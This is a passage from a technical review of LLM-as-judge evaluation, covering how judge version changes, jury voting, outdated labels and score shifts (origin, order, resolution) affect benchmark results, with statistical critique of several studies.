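Bellibatlu and colleagues derive the same expression for two wordings. Because the expression squares the differences, a few complete reversals can produce the same excess as many partial shifts. In this example, the old version might always choose B and the new one always choose A on 7% of items. Or the old version might choose A 25% of the time and the new one 75% of the time on 28% of items. Both cases fit all the figures, but the second affects four times as many items.

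The team needs the noise floor of both versions. If the new version disagreed with itself on 25% of items instead of 13%, the average floor would be 19%, and disagreement between the versions would exceed it by only 1 point. The version change would then have made the judge noisier, with little other effect on its verdicts. In a test by Zhang and Yang, the flip rate for the top 30% of items was 27.3% between two GPT versions, but 18.2% between two passes of the newer one.

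A benchmark that compares versions should therefore run each version at least twice on the same items, with the same prompt, settings and answer order. Alternating the versions over the same few days keeps changes in server load from affecting only one of them. Two runs are enough to estimate the average floor, but identifying which items changed takes more runs, especially for close calls. Using 1,000 items instead of 100 reduces the standard error of the 7-point excess from nearly 5 points to about 1.5, assuming the three disagreement rates are independent.

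Repeating the runs with a second, equivalent prompt would show whether the version change matters more than a harmless rewording. The team has to run the old version's repeats before the provider retires it, because they can't measure its noise floor afterwards.

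## Accuracy with newer judges, newer responses and older labels

Repeat runs can show that two versions of a judge behave differently, but only reference labels can show which is better. Even then, the reason for the difference may be unclear.

Yang and colleagues call this "evaluator-replacement ambiguity". The new judge may be more capable, have different biases or fail on different kinds of items, or the parser may handle its replies differently. Accuracy alone doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

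### Larger judges and newer releases

Yang and colleagues tested two kinds of judge upgrade. They compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's model, from M2 to M2.7. They used three sets of response pairs and 200 single answers from Judge's Verdict. Two judges from other companies, GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro, served as references.

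| Dataset | Items | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Most accurate judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 419 | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| PandaLM | 894 | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax M2.7, 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | 1,997 | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict | 200 | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

The largest Qwen model did better than the smallest (1.7B) on only two of the four datasets. On LLMBar, it scored 21.5 points higher, and 15.4 of those points came from the step from 1.7B to 4B.

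Yang and colleagues checked each step on the three sets of pairs with McNemar's test, which ignores items that both judges get right or both get wrong. If only the old judge is right on $b$ items and only the new one on $c$, the gain in accuracy over $n$ items is $(c-b)/n$. Two equally good judges should split the $b+c$ items about evenly. Some of the 18 tests could look significant by chance, so they applied the Holm correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be at most 0.05/18, the next smallest at most 0.05/17, and so on until one fails.

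Only the step from 1.7B to 4B passed the corrected test, and it did so on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. None of the nine MiniMax tests had a p-value below 0.05 even before the correction, and no release changed accuracy on the pairs by more than 2.2 points.

These results don't show that the MiniMax releases are equally good judges. Suppose a new release is really 2 points more accurate on LLMBar, and only one of the two judges is right on 10% of items. The new judge alone would be right on about 25 items and the old one alone on about 17, which gives a p-value of about 0.28. The test would detect this gain only about a quarter of the time, and would need nearly 2,000 items to detect it 80% of the time. Small gains can also add up across releases, and Yang and colleagues tested only neighbouring ones.

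The results also don't show that size matters more than release date. The smallest Qwen model scored below chance (50%) on LLMBar, so it had plenty of room to improve. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't compare the two upgrade paths with each other. The labels also limit how much improvement from an upgrade can be measured. On Judge's Verdict, the best judge's kappa was already 0.62, higher than the 0.56 between people.

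A larger judge's advantage can depend on who supplied the labels. As the judges that Narayanan tested grew from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, their average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but their correlation with the crowdworkers stayed near zero. A team with only the crowdworkers' labels would have concluded that size made no difference. According to Zhang and Yang, being newer doesn't determine whether a judge's scores rise or fall.

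### Bias after an upgrade

The stronger judges in Yang and colleagues' study were less biased than the weaker ones, but they still showed some bias. On LLMBar, reversing the order of the responses changed 32.0% of Qwen3 1.7B's verdicts and between 11.7% and 14.7% of those from the four MiniMax models. The newest MiniMax release, M2.7, had the highest rate of the four, though a gap of three points on 419 items could be due to chance. Stronger judges were also less sensitive to padding and to the granularity of the rating scale.

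Across the eight judges, the correlation between accuracy and flip rate was −0.96. This correlation is partly arithmetic, because each LLMBar pair has one right answer and a verdict that flips must be wrong in one of the two orders. A judge with an average accuracy of 90% over both orders could still flip on anywhere from 0% to 20% of pairs, so testing both orders is useful.

### Juries that repeat the same mistake

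A team can take the majority of several votes instead of replacing a judge, but this improves accuracy only if the votes are wrong in different cases.

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs. It's always right on 55 of them, always wrong on 25, and right three times out of four on the other 20. A single vote gets 70 pairs right on average. A majority of three gets about 72 and a majority of five about 73, but adding more votes can't raise the average above 75. If the judge instead had a 70% chance of being right on every vote, independent of its other votes, a majority of three would get about 78 right and a majority of five about 84.

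The error correlation $\rho$ measures how far votes on the same item tend to be right or wrong together. It is 0 for independent votes, 1 for a judge that always repeats itself, and 0.82 in this example. Yang and colleagues predicted the accuracy of juries by assuming that a judge's chance of being right varies across items according to a beta distribution:

$$q \sim \text{Beta}(ps,\,(1-p)s), \qquad s = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

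Here $p$ is the judge's overall accuracy and $q$ is its chance of being right on a particular item. These predictions were typically off by 0.8 points on LLMBar, compared with 7.8 points for predictions that assumed independence.

They estimated $\rho$ by sampling each judge repeatedly at temperature 0.7. On LLMBar it was between 0.94 and 0.97 for the Qwen models and between 0.66 and 0.71 for the MiniMax models. Qwen3 1.7B's accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. This is an odd example of gains lost because votes aren't independent. The judge is wrong more often than right, so five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%.

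Mixing different models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families answer questions about whether one statement follows from or explains another. The labels came from the majority of 100 people. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\bar\phi$, then $k$ judges are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

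independent votes. On the main dataset, $\bar\phi$ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items.

The panel was 0.2 points more accurate than its best member on that dataset, but 6.5 and 2.5 points less accurate on two others. Comparing the panel with its best member is a little harsh, since a team without labels doesn't know which judge is best. The panel was 4.5 points more accurate than the average judge on the main dataset.

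In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, a panel of 21 judge configurations was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes but still outperformed every individual judge. The judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding another family helps more than adding another prompt. At a correlation of 0.34, three judges from different families would be equivalent to about 1.8 independent votes. Yang and colleagues want studies to report the error correlation along with the size of the jury.

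When Qwen3 4B debated GLM-5.1, the final verdicts were 89.7% accurate, almost the same as GLM-5.1's 90.0% on its own. The weaker judge may simply have adopted the stronger one's verdicts, but the missing parser logs leave other explanations open.

### The same judge with newer responses

An unchanged judge can also become less accurate because the systems it judges change. Singh and colleagues studied this in fine-tuned judges, in a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference. They collected responses from older, weaker models such as Gemma 2 9B and newer, stronger ones such as Gemma 3 12B. On DeepScaleR, a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, the older models solved 17% to 26% of problems per attempt and the newer ones 42% to 50%. They also used MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields.

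Each test pair contained a right and a wrong answer from the same model. As on JudgeBench, a judge had to pick the right answer in both orders. Singh and colleagues trained judges from Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral 24B, using GPT-4o's judgements as examples. Supervised fine-tuning taught the judges to imitate correct judgements, direct preference optimisation (DPO) taught them to prefer correct judgements to incorrect ones, and a third method combined the two.

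If $J_{\text{old}}$ and $J_{\text{new}}$ are judges trained on older and newer responses, and $\text{Acc}_{\text{old}}$ and $\text{Acc}_{\text{new}}$ are accuracies on those kinds of response, the main measures are

$$\text{future-proofing} = \text{Acc}_{\text{new}}(J_{\text{old}}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{old}}(J_{\text{old}})$$

$$\text{refresh advantage} = \text{Acc}_{\text{new}}(J_{\text{new}}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{new}}(J_{\text{old}})$$

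$$\text{backward compatibility} = \text{Acc}_{\text{old}}(J_{\text{new}}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{old}}(J_{\text{old}})$$

Question generalisation is a judge's accuracy on unseen questions minus its accuracy on new responses to its training questions. The table gives results in percentage points, calculated from the published scores.

| Measure | Range on DeepScaleR | Average on DeepScaleR | Average on MMLU-Pro |
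|---|---|---|---|
| Future-proofing | −6.2 to −0.9 | −3.6 | −0.9 |
| Refresh advantage | +0.3 to +7.6 | +4.1 | +2.7 |
| Backward compatibility | −3.3 to +2.1 | −1.1 | +0.7 |
| Question generalisation | −10.2 to +0.6 | −4.9 | −2.8 |

Singh and colleagues interpret the first row as a failure to generalise to newer responses, but the newer responses are probably just harder to judge. Before any training as judges, the same models lost about as much accuracy on them, an average of 3.5 points on DeepScaleR and 1.4 on MMLU-Pro. One possible reason, suggested by *Variation in Verification* (2025), is that weak models often contradict themselves when they make a mistake, whereas strong models tend to reason consistently from an early mistake, so their wrong solutions look sound.

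The refresh advantage compares two judges on the same pairs, so it is better evidence that training data goes out of date. Training on newer responses improved accuracy on newer responses in all 15 combinations of dataset, model and method. It changed accuracy on older responses much less, so a retrained judge can usually replace the old one.

Two of the paper's other conclusions don't match its scores. Singh and colleagues write that larger judges gain more from newer training data, and give Mistral 24B's gain with DPO on DeepScaleR as 7.6 points. Based on their scores, the gain was 4.4 points, about the same as Ministral 8B's 4.3 and below Llama 3.1 8B's 7.0, though the larger judge did gain more on MMLU-Pro. They also report that, for Ministral 8B and Mistral 24B, training an old judge further on newer responses nearly removes the advantage of retraining from scratch. But after the extra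 training, these judges were still 4.3 and 3.7 points behind judges retrained from scratch, compared with 4.3 and 4.4 before.

New questions lowered accuracy more than new responses did. This was not because the new questions were harder, since the untrained models' accuracy on the two sets of DeepScaleR questions differed by only 0.3 points on average. A team that tests a fine-tuned judge on questions from the judge's training data will therefore overestimate how well it handles new ones.

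Keeping a judge pinned can also exaggerate a product's progress. Suppose the judge accepts every correct answer. The old system answers 60% of questions correctly, and the judge accepts 20% of its wrong answers, for a pass rate of 68%. The new system answers 70% correctly, but its mistakes are more convincing and the judge accepts 40% of them, for a pass rate of 82%. The pass rate has risen by 14 points, although accuracy has risen by only 10.

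### Labels that go out of date

Human labels can become outdated within a single session. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners grade a model's outputs, mostly lists of names it had extracted from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two at first rejected any list that contained something other than a proper noun, but later decided that a list could pass if most of its entries were proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues named this "criteria drift".

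*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports similar changes but raises the question of whether people's standards really change or graders are reacting to the particular outputs in front of them. A real change is more likely to carry over to the next batch of outputs. Either way, graders should recheck their early labels once their criteria have settled.

*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* measured changes in researchers' judgments over a longer period. In each of two waves, a median of 23 days apart, 63 researchers at Duke University rated seven research ideas, one of which was the same both times. With no outliers removed, the repeated idea's score rose by 0.44 points on a 0 to 10 scale (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01). The relative weight that researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity didn't change significantly.

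Individual ratings were very noisy. Test-retest reliability was 0.59, and one person's score would have to change by about 4.4 points before the change clearly exceeded the noise. This poor repeatability doesn't by itself show that standards drifted in one direction. A separate group of 24 people rated all seven ideas twice, and their average rose by only 0.13 points, also within the margin of error. The 1.26 million votes that Chen and colleagues studied are much stronger evidence of a changing human standard.

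The Duke study also tuned a model to the first wave's ratings and used it to choose ideas for the second. The new selection scored 0.29 points higher than the old one, but 0.16 points lower after subtracting each person's change on the repeated idea. The paper concludes that the gain was only temporary. But the interval for the corrected figure runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so the tuning could have produced a real gain of 0.29 or more. The correction is noisy because it relies on one repeated idea per person, and several would have made a better test.

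Labels for factual questions can go out of date even if people's standards stay the same. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked up current answers to time-sensitive questions in five benchmarks. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the stored answers no longer matched. One benchmark still listed China, not India, as the most populous country. For 8% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the model and benchmark, the model gave an up-to-date answer that the benchmark marked wrong.

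The 64% figure for BoolQ is suspicious because the questions are yes-or-no, so even random answers would disagree with the labels only about half the time. Some of the mismatches may come from how the study compared answers. Its automatic search for current answers was also only about 90% accurate in a manual check.

Outdated labels can make a better judge look worse. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's labels are out of date, and the old judge agrees with all of them because it learned the same outdated facts. A new judge that knows the current facts, but is otherwise identical, will appear 5 percentage points less accurate. That gap is more than twice the largest change between neighbouring MiniMax releases.

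When each item has two possible verdicts, people can check for this by relabelling only the items on which the judges disagree, because the difference in accuracy depends only on those items. In the LLMBar example, that is about 42 of 419 items. The people relabelling them should not see either verdict or the old label. This corrects the comparison between the two judges but not their overall accuracy, because both may still agree with outdated labels on the other items.

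## Three ways scores change when a judge is replaced

Two versions of a judge can be equally accurate and still score the same items differently. Zhang and Yang argue that the right response depends on how the scores differ. The whole scale may have moved up or down (an origin change), items may have changed rank (an order change), or scores may have bunched together (a resolution change). Neither the accuracy comparisons by Yang and colleagues nor a change in the average score distinguishes between these.

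### A judge as a scoring function

In Zhang and Yang's model, version $v$ of a judge gives item $x$ the score

$$s_v(x) = g_v(w_v^\top z(x) + b_v)$$

Here $z(x)$ lists the judge's assessments of the item on separate criteria, such as soundness and novelty. The weights $w_v$ set how much each criterion counts, the offset $b_v$ raises or lowers every item, and the increasing function $g_v$ turns the result into a score. An origin change is a new offset $b_v$, an order change is a new balance between the weights, and a resolution change is a flatter $g_v$, which gives different items nearly the same score.

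Suppose an old judge weights soundness and novelty equally and rounds to the nearest half point. The table shows its scores for five items and those of three possible replacements.

| Item | Soundness, novelty | Old judge | Origin change | Order change | Resolution change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 8 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| B | 5, 9 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| C | 7, 5 | 6 | 7 | 6.5 | 7 |
| D | 4, 6 | 5 | 6 | 4.5 | 7 |
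| E | 6, 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Average | | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 |

The origin change adds a point to every item's score, and subtracting that point restores the old scores. The order change gives soundness three times the weight of novelty, so B and C swap places, as do D and E. The resolution change puts every score between 6.8 and 7.2, so they all round to 7.

A team that looked only at averages would see the same one-point rise from a harmless shift and from a judge that no longer distinguishes between the items. It would see no change from the judge that reordered four of the five items.

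### Why a conversion can't restore a changed order

Any conversion that keeps higher scores higher will leave B above C, but the new judge ranks C above B. A lookup table that turns 7 into 6 and 6 into 6.5 would fit both items, but it would fail on a sixth item with soundness 5 and novelty 7. The old judge gives both this item and C a 6, while the new judge gives it 5.5 and C 6.5, so no function of the old score can produce both new scores.

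The general argument uses the difference between two items' assessments, $u = z(x_1) - z(x_2)$. The old judge ranks $x_1$ higher when $w_o^\top u > 0$, and the new judge does so when $w_n^\top u > 0$. If the new weights are a positive multiple of the old ones, $w_n = c\,w_o$, these conditions always agree and a conversion exists:

$$h(s) = g_n\big(c\,(g_o^{-1}(s) - b_o) + b_n\big)$$

If the balance of the weights has changed, the two judges can rank a pair of items in opposite orders. For B and C, the difference $u$ is (−2, 4), which gives a score difference of +1 with the old weights and −0.5 with the new ones. A sufficiently varied set of items will contain such pairs.

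Under the model, both versions assess each item in the same way and differ only in how they turn the assessments into a score. That may not be true. Zhang and Yang had another LLM compare the reasons that each pair of versions wrote for its scores. Among proposals whose score moved by at least a point, the reasons were essentially the same in 46% of cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. Nobody checked these comparisons by hand, but they suggest that new versions often notice different defects, and converting the scores can't correct for that either.

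### Six judges and 348 proposals

The items were research proposals from an existing benchmark, *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the hypothesis and experimental plan from papers submitted to the ICLR conference, leaving out the results. The benchmark labels a proposal sound if the paper's average soundness score from reviewers was at least 3, and unsound if it was 2 or lower.

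These labels are imperfect because the reviewers had read the full papers, including the results. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plans alone. The published results imply that the two sets of labels matched on 260 proposals, for a kappa of about 0.53. In 50 of the 67 disagreements, the researcher rejected a plan that the reviewers had considered sound. This uncertainty affects claims about which judge is better, but not the size of a shift between two judges.

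Zhang and Yang set aside 48 of their 348 proposals as anchors (12 clean, 12 flawed and 24 they call natural) and used the other 300 as the pool. They compared old and new versions from three families of open-weight models, using fixed copies of the weights so that no provider could change them. Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 and Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 are updates at the same size, while Gemma 3 to 4 is a new generation with slightly more parameters.

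Zhang and Yang preregistered the study in six stages, recording the prompts, code and planned analyses for each stage before any judge produced output for it. They also logged 17 amendments, each before seeing the results it affected, and released all 14,882 judge calls.

### Results for the three families

The table gives shifts and separation in standard deviations (SD). Separation is the gap between a judge's average scores for clean and flawed anchors. The Qwen and Gemma pool figures come from 220 proposals and the Mistral figures from all 300.

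| | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Gemma 3 → 4 | Mistral-Small 3.1 → 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift on anchors | 0.31 more lenient | 0.30 stricter | 0.65 more lenient |
| Shift on pool | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter | 0.45 more lenient |
| Separation | 1.88 → 3.17 | 1.00 → 3.92 | 0.73 → 0.24 |
| Kendall's tau between versions | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Share of top 30% replaced | 37% | 39% | 59% |
| Pairs with the same score | 18% | 26% | 86% |

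A newer judge can be more lenient than the one it replaces. Zhang and Yang tested the common assumption that newer judges are harsher, and found that Qwen's new version was more lenient on weak, middling and strong proposals. The direction of the change doesn't seem to be fixed within a model family either, since *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that shifts in essay scores varied in sign and size from one update to the next.

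The evidence that Gemma 4 is stricter on average is weak. The shift on the anchors was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests, and the confidence interval for the pool included zero. The average also combines large shifts in opposite directions. Gemma 4 was 0.80 SD stricter on the third of proposals that reviewers had rated lowest, but 0.43 SD more lenient on the top third.

This reversal alone doesn't rule out a single conversion, although Zhang and Yang take it as a sign that none could work. A conversion that turns 5 into 4 and 8 into 9 is stricter on weak items and more lenient on strong ones, yet it keeps them in order. In the model, this corresponds to a steeper $g_v$, a kind of change that the three classes leave out. Better evidence of reordering is that the two Gemma versions agreed with each other much less (tau = 0.51) than each agreed with itself on repeat runs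 (0.70 and 0.82).

In pairwise judging, the average score can also stay nearly the same while many verdicts change. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge of two models' answers to 500 prompts. The overall score moved by 0.18 points out of 100, but the outcome changed on 38.3% of prompts, 19.0 percentage points more than when GPT-4.1 judged the same answers again. The comparison didn't account for how often Gemini's verdicts change on a rerun, so some of the excess could be noise from the new judge.

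### Mistral's single score

As a judge of research proposals, Mistral 3.2 gave 93% of the pool the same score, although its model card describes it as a "minor update". Red Hat's *Mistral-Small-3.2-24B-Instruct-2506*, which reposts the card, lists better instruction following, fewer repetition errors and more robust function calling. In other categories, the model should match or slightly improve on its predecessor, according to the card.

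The model's comments were still specific to each proposal, and all 252 replies checked had a readable score. When Zhang and Yang asked for a list of defects instead of a score, Mistral 3.2 listed an average of 8.75 defects for flawed anchors and 8.0 for clean ones. Mistral 3.1 had listed more defects for the clean anchors than for the flawed ones.

Changing the temperature made little difference, but rewording the prompt helped. At the original temperature, the new wording raised the standard deviation of Mistral 3.2's anchor scores from 0.31 to 0.53. Mistral 3.1's standard deviation was 0.94 under the original prompt. The narrow spread of scores therefore depends on the combination of weights and prompt.

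*The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of loss by dividing 1 by the probability that two items share a score. The result is the number of equally used score levels that would produce as many ties. By this measure, Mistral 3.2 used only about 1.2 levels.

They also warn that some versions of Kendall's tau give too high a score to a judge that produces many ties. Tau-a divides by the total number of pairs, while tau-b divides by a smaller number when there are ties. Suppose the correct order is A, B, C, and a judge accepts A and B but rejects C. Tau-a is 0.67 and tau-b is 0.82, but a team choosing one winner would pick A only half the time. With 86% of pairs tied, Mistral's tau-a couldn't exceed 0.14, so the published 0.18 must come from a version that adjusts for ties.

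Ties also make the 59% change in the top 30% hard to interpret. When 93% of proposals share a score, the tie-breaking rule determines most of the selection. Choosing proposals at random would replace about 70% of any earlier selection. Mistral 3.1's scores were noisy too. When it scored the pool again, 38% of the proposals in its own top 30% changed.

The paper's figures for this measure are inconsistent. An appendix gives a range of 34% to 52% for the three families instead of 37% to 59%, and its other results imply 34% for Mistral and 52% for Gemma. Different handling of ties may explain part of the discrepancy. The collapse doesn't depend on which range is right, because the 93% comes directly from the scores.

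A team with this problem might recover the lost distinctions by asking the judge to compare answers directly. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) examined 3,662 pairs of answers that GPT-5 had scored equally, although the reference labels favoured one answer in each pair. When GPT-5 compared the two directly, it chose the favoured answer 78.5% of the time. Nobody has run this test on Mistral 3.2, but its defect lists suggest that it can still tell some proposals apart.

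### Giving both versions the same facts

Two versions of a judge might score a proposal differently because one has more information about it. If so, giving both the same information should bring their scores closer together. Zhang and Yang tested this by adding a packet of facts about each proposal to the prompt. As a placebo, they also tried packets of general facts about the field, such as a definition of reinforcement learning.

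| Gap between versions, in SD | No packet | Facts about the proposal | Placebo facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (80 proposals) | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Gemma (48 proposals) | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

Across both families, the real facts narrowed the gap by 0.06 SD on average, and the data rule out an effect of 0.143 SD or more. The placebo facts narrowed it by at least as much. Zhang and Yang conclude that the small effect came from the packet's format, not its content. Without the placebo, they might have credited the facts with a small improvement in Qwen.

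The test is weak evidence against a knowledge gap. In the published example, the "facts" mostly restate the proposal, such as which datasets it will use, and both judges had already read that. The packets also touched on only about 5% of the risks that reviewers had identified. They couldn't supply background knowledge that only one version had, such as an earlier paper showing that a method fails.

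Some evidence suggests that knowledge plays a role. The new Qwen recognised the source paper of 29% of proposals, and the old one 12%. The gap between versions was 0.155 SD larger on recognised proposals. This difference fell to 0.04 SD with real facts but stayed at 0.16 SD with placebo facts. However, the recognised papers were older and had higher review scores, and the reduction could be due to chance.

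Zhang and Yang also gave the judges a short list of each proposal's defects, based on its reviews. On flawed proposals, this closed Qwen's gap by 0.33 SD more than the fact packets had, but Gemma's by only 0.05 SD more. An unplanned comparison with lists taken from other proposals suggested a real effect of 0.21 SD. A preregistered repeat with Mistral found −0.08 SD, which they call null. But the repeat had only 33 proposals and could reliably detect only effects of about 0.59 SD or larger, so it is weak evidence against an effect of 0.21 SD.

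Irrelevant criticism also lowered the old Qwen's scores much more than the new one's. When a clean proposal came with a mismatched list, which described another proposal's defects, the old version lowered its score by 0.95 points and the new one by 0.30.

### What conversions achieved

Zhang and Yang fitted a straight-line conversion to 24 anchors and checked it on other proposals. They had decided in advance that it should remove at least two-thirds of the average gap, but it did so for neither Qwen nor Gemma. Qwen's gap went from 0.18 SD to 0.20 SD in the other direction, and Gemma's grew from 0.06 to 0.74 SD. The old Gemma had given every anchor a score between 6 and 8, which left too little range to estimate a slope.

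A more representative sample helped with Qwen. Lines fitted to 40 random proposals from the pool removed a median of 76% of Qwen's average gap. For Gemma, the median was only 25%, even with 80 proposals.

Predicting individual scores was harder. Adding the average anchor shift to the old scores raised the typical error from 0.83 to 0.87 points, and fitting a straight line instead lowered it only to 0.81. The rise suggests that Qwen's change was not a constant shift across all scores.

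Even a line fitted to the whole pool removed less than 8% of the spread in the differences between versions. Zhang and Yang treat this as evidence that the versions respond to different properties of the proposals. That is plausible for Gemma, because the differences were largely the same when both versions scored the pool again (a correlation of 0.81). For Qwen, the correlation was only 0.25, so about three-quarters of the variance in its differences was noise, which we shouldn't expect any conversion to remove.

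Conversions are more useful when a team can rescore only some of its items and has to combine old and new scores in one list. Without a conversion, items rescored by a more lenient judge get an unfair advantage. In a simulation with Qwen, converting the old scores increased the overlap with the new judge's full top-30% selection from 78% to 83%.

### An audit before replacement

The proposed remedy is to test the new judge on anchors before using it. Scoring 48 anchors twice with each version of the judge takes 192 calls, close to the roughly 200 that Zhang and Yang recommend. A team applies the audit's three checks in order.

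| Check | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | More than half the items get the same score, or separation is below 0.30 | Don't use the new judge |
| Order | Tau between versions is below the repeat-run tau of both | Rescore the items or keep the old judge |
| Origin | The versions disagree on acceptance for more than 10% of items | Calibrate the scores on the anchors |

The order of the checks matters because calibration is pointless if the scores have collapsed, and it can't repair a changed ranking.

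Zhang and Yang then tried the audit on two pairs of commercial models, using 288 calls for each. GPT-5.5 scored the anchors 0.45 SD lower than GPT-5.4, but its separation was still 3.11. On 12.5% of anchors, the two versions disagreed about whether the proposal reached the acceptance score of 6, which triggered calibration. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 0.42 SD more lenient than V4 Flash and disagreed with it on 16.7% of anchors, which also triggered calibration. Flash and Pro are different tiers of the same model generation, so this was a switch between products rather than an update.

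The GPT versions also scored 220 proposals from the pool. The shift was larger for these, at 0.73 SD, and the versions disagreed on acceptance for 33% of them. Calibrating the old scores on the anchors reduced the disagreement to 19%. The calibration preserved the order of the scores, so it didn't change which proposals were in the top 30%.

Calibration therefore matters most to teams with a fixed pass mark. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.5 had very different acceptance rates, although their percentile rankings of the papers correlated at 0.73.

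### How reliable the audit is

Zhang and Yang chose the thresholds by convention but formalised them after seeing data from the open-weight models. As a check, they left out one family at a time and chose the acceptance threshold using the other two. The decisions were the same, and any threshold from 2% to 12% would have worked for all three families. With so few cases, this shows only that the exact threshold made little difference in these cases.

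The separation threshold barely detected the Mistral collapse. Mistral 3.2's separation was 0.24, and it fell below 0.30 in only 51% of Zhang and Yang's resamples of the anchors. The share of identical scores is a much safer signal, but using both can still miss a partial collapse. With the reworded prompt and a temperature of 0, exactly half of Mistral 3.2's scores were the same and its separation was 1.64, so it would have passed both checks. Its scores were still about 42% less spread out than those of Mistral 3.1 under the original prompt.

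The acceptance check is imprecise with so few anchors. GPT's 12.5% is six of the 48 anchors, which is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 25%. The 10% threshold also doesn't account for the noise floor. Zhang and Yang advise checking results near the threshold on a larger set.

Anchors can make a shift look larger or smaller than it is. Gemma's shift was 0.30 SD on the anchors but 0.11 on the pool, while GPT's was 0.45 on the anchors and 0.73 on the pool. Because Gemma 4 is stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, its average shift depends on how many of each the anchors include. A team needs anchors with roughly the same mix as its real items to estimate the average shift, and enough clear successes and failures to measure the separation between them.

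The anchors also have to come from the task the judge will score. On 48 code-review items, Qwen showed no clear shift, and Mistral 3.2 became 0.79 SD more lenient without collapsing, so auditors who tested only on code would have approved the judge that failed on proposals.

### Applying the order check to the paper's own cases

Zhang and Yang describe Qwen as mainly an origin change, but applying their own rule leads to a different diagnosis. The table compares the published diagnoses with the results of applying the three checks in order. The GPT and DeepSeek figures are for anchors, and the others are for the pool.

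| Replacement | Tau between versions | Repeat-run tau, old and new | Published diagnosis | Result of the full rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.61 | 0.70, 0.68 | Mainly origin | Order |
| Gemma | 0.51 | 0.70, 0.82 | Order | Order |
| Mistral | 0.19 | 0.34, 0.76 | Resolution | Resolution |
| GPT | 0.85 | 0.89, 0.92 | Origin | Order |
| DeepSeek | 0.73 | Not reported | Origin | Unknown |

The successful tests on GPT and DeepSeek don't resolve the conflict, because they left out the order check. They used only the separation and acceptance checks, the two whose thresholds were fixed in advance, and those can't diagnose an order change. Gemma would have been assigned to calibration, where every conversion Zhang and Yang tried raised the typical error from 1.01 points to at least 1.20.

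The order check is too sensitive because any shortfall in tau, however small, triggers it. If two versions were identical, chance alone would make the tau between them the lowest of the three values roughly a third of the time. With enough items, almost any real replacement would fail, even one that barely changed the ranking.

The size of the shortfall is more informative. If scores are roughly normal, correcting for each version's noise gives an estimated correlation of about 0.93 between the two Qwen versions and 0.77 between the two Gemma versions. "Mainly origin" is therefore a fair description of Qwen, but a team following the audit as written would rescore everything or keep the old judge.

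Whether Qwen's small reordering matters depends on how the team uses the scores. If the team reports an average, calibration on a representative sample is probably enough. If it funds the top 30% of 220 proposals, the version change replaces about 8 more of the 66 winners than rerunning the same version would. The team could decide in advance how many extra replacements to accept, and use enough anchors to estimate that number.

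A changed order can also be an improvement, and none of the three checks measures that. Gemma 4's scores correlated at 0.59 with reviewers' soundness ratings, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five open-weight judges. A team that followed the audit's advice and kept Gemma 3 would have rejected the best judge in the study.

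## Judges as raters: severity, version shifts and score conversion

Examination boards had a version of this problem long before LLM judges existed, because different people grade different exam papers. Research on human graders describes several kinds of error. Severity is a tendency to score lower than a reference on the same work, and leniency is the opposite. Halo occurs when a grader's general impression influences separate scores, as when an elegant essay also gets high marks for a weak argument. Rater drift is a change in a grader's standards over time. Examiners use equating to convert scores from different graders or different forms of a test to one scale, so that they can be compared.

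### The many-facet Rasch model

The usual way to separate a grader's severity from the quality of the work is the many-facet Rasch model. In Sunkavalli's *LLM Judges as Raters*, it takes this form:

$$\log \frac{P_{njdrk}}{P_{njdr(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \alpha_j - \delta_d - \rho_r - \tau_k$$

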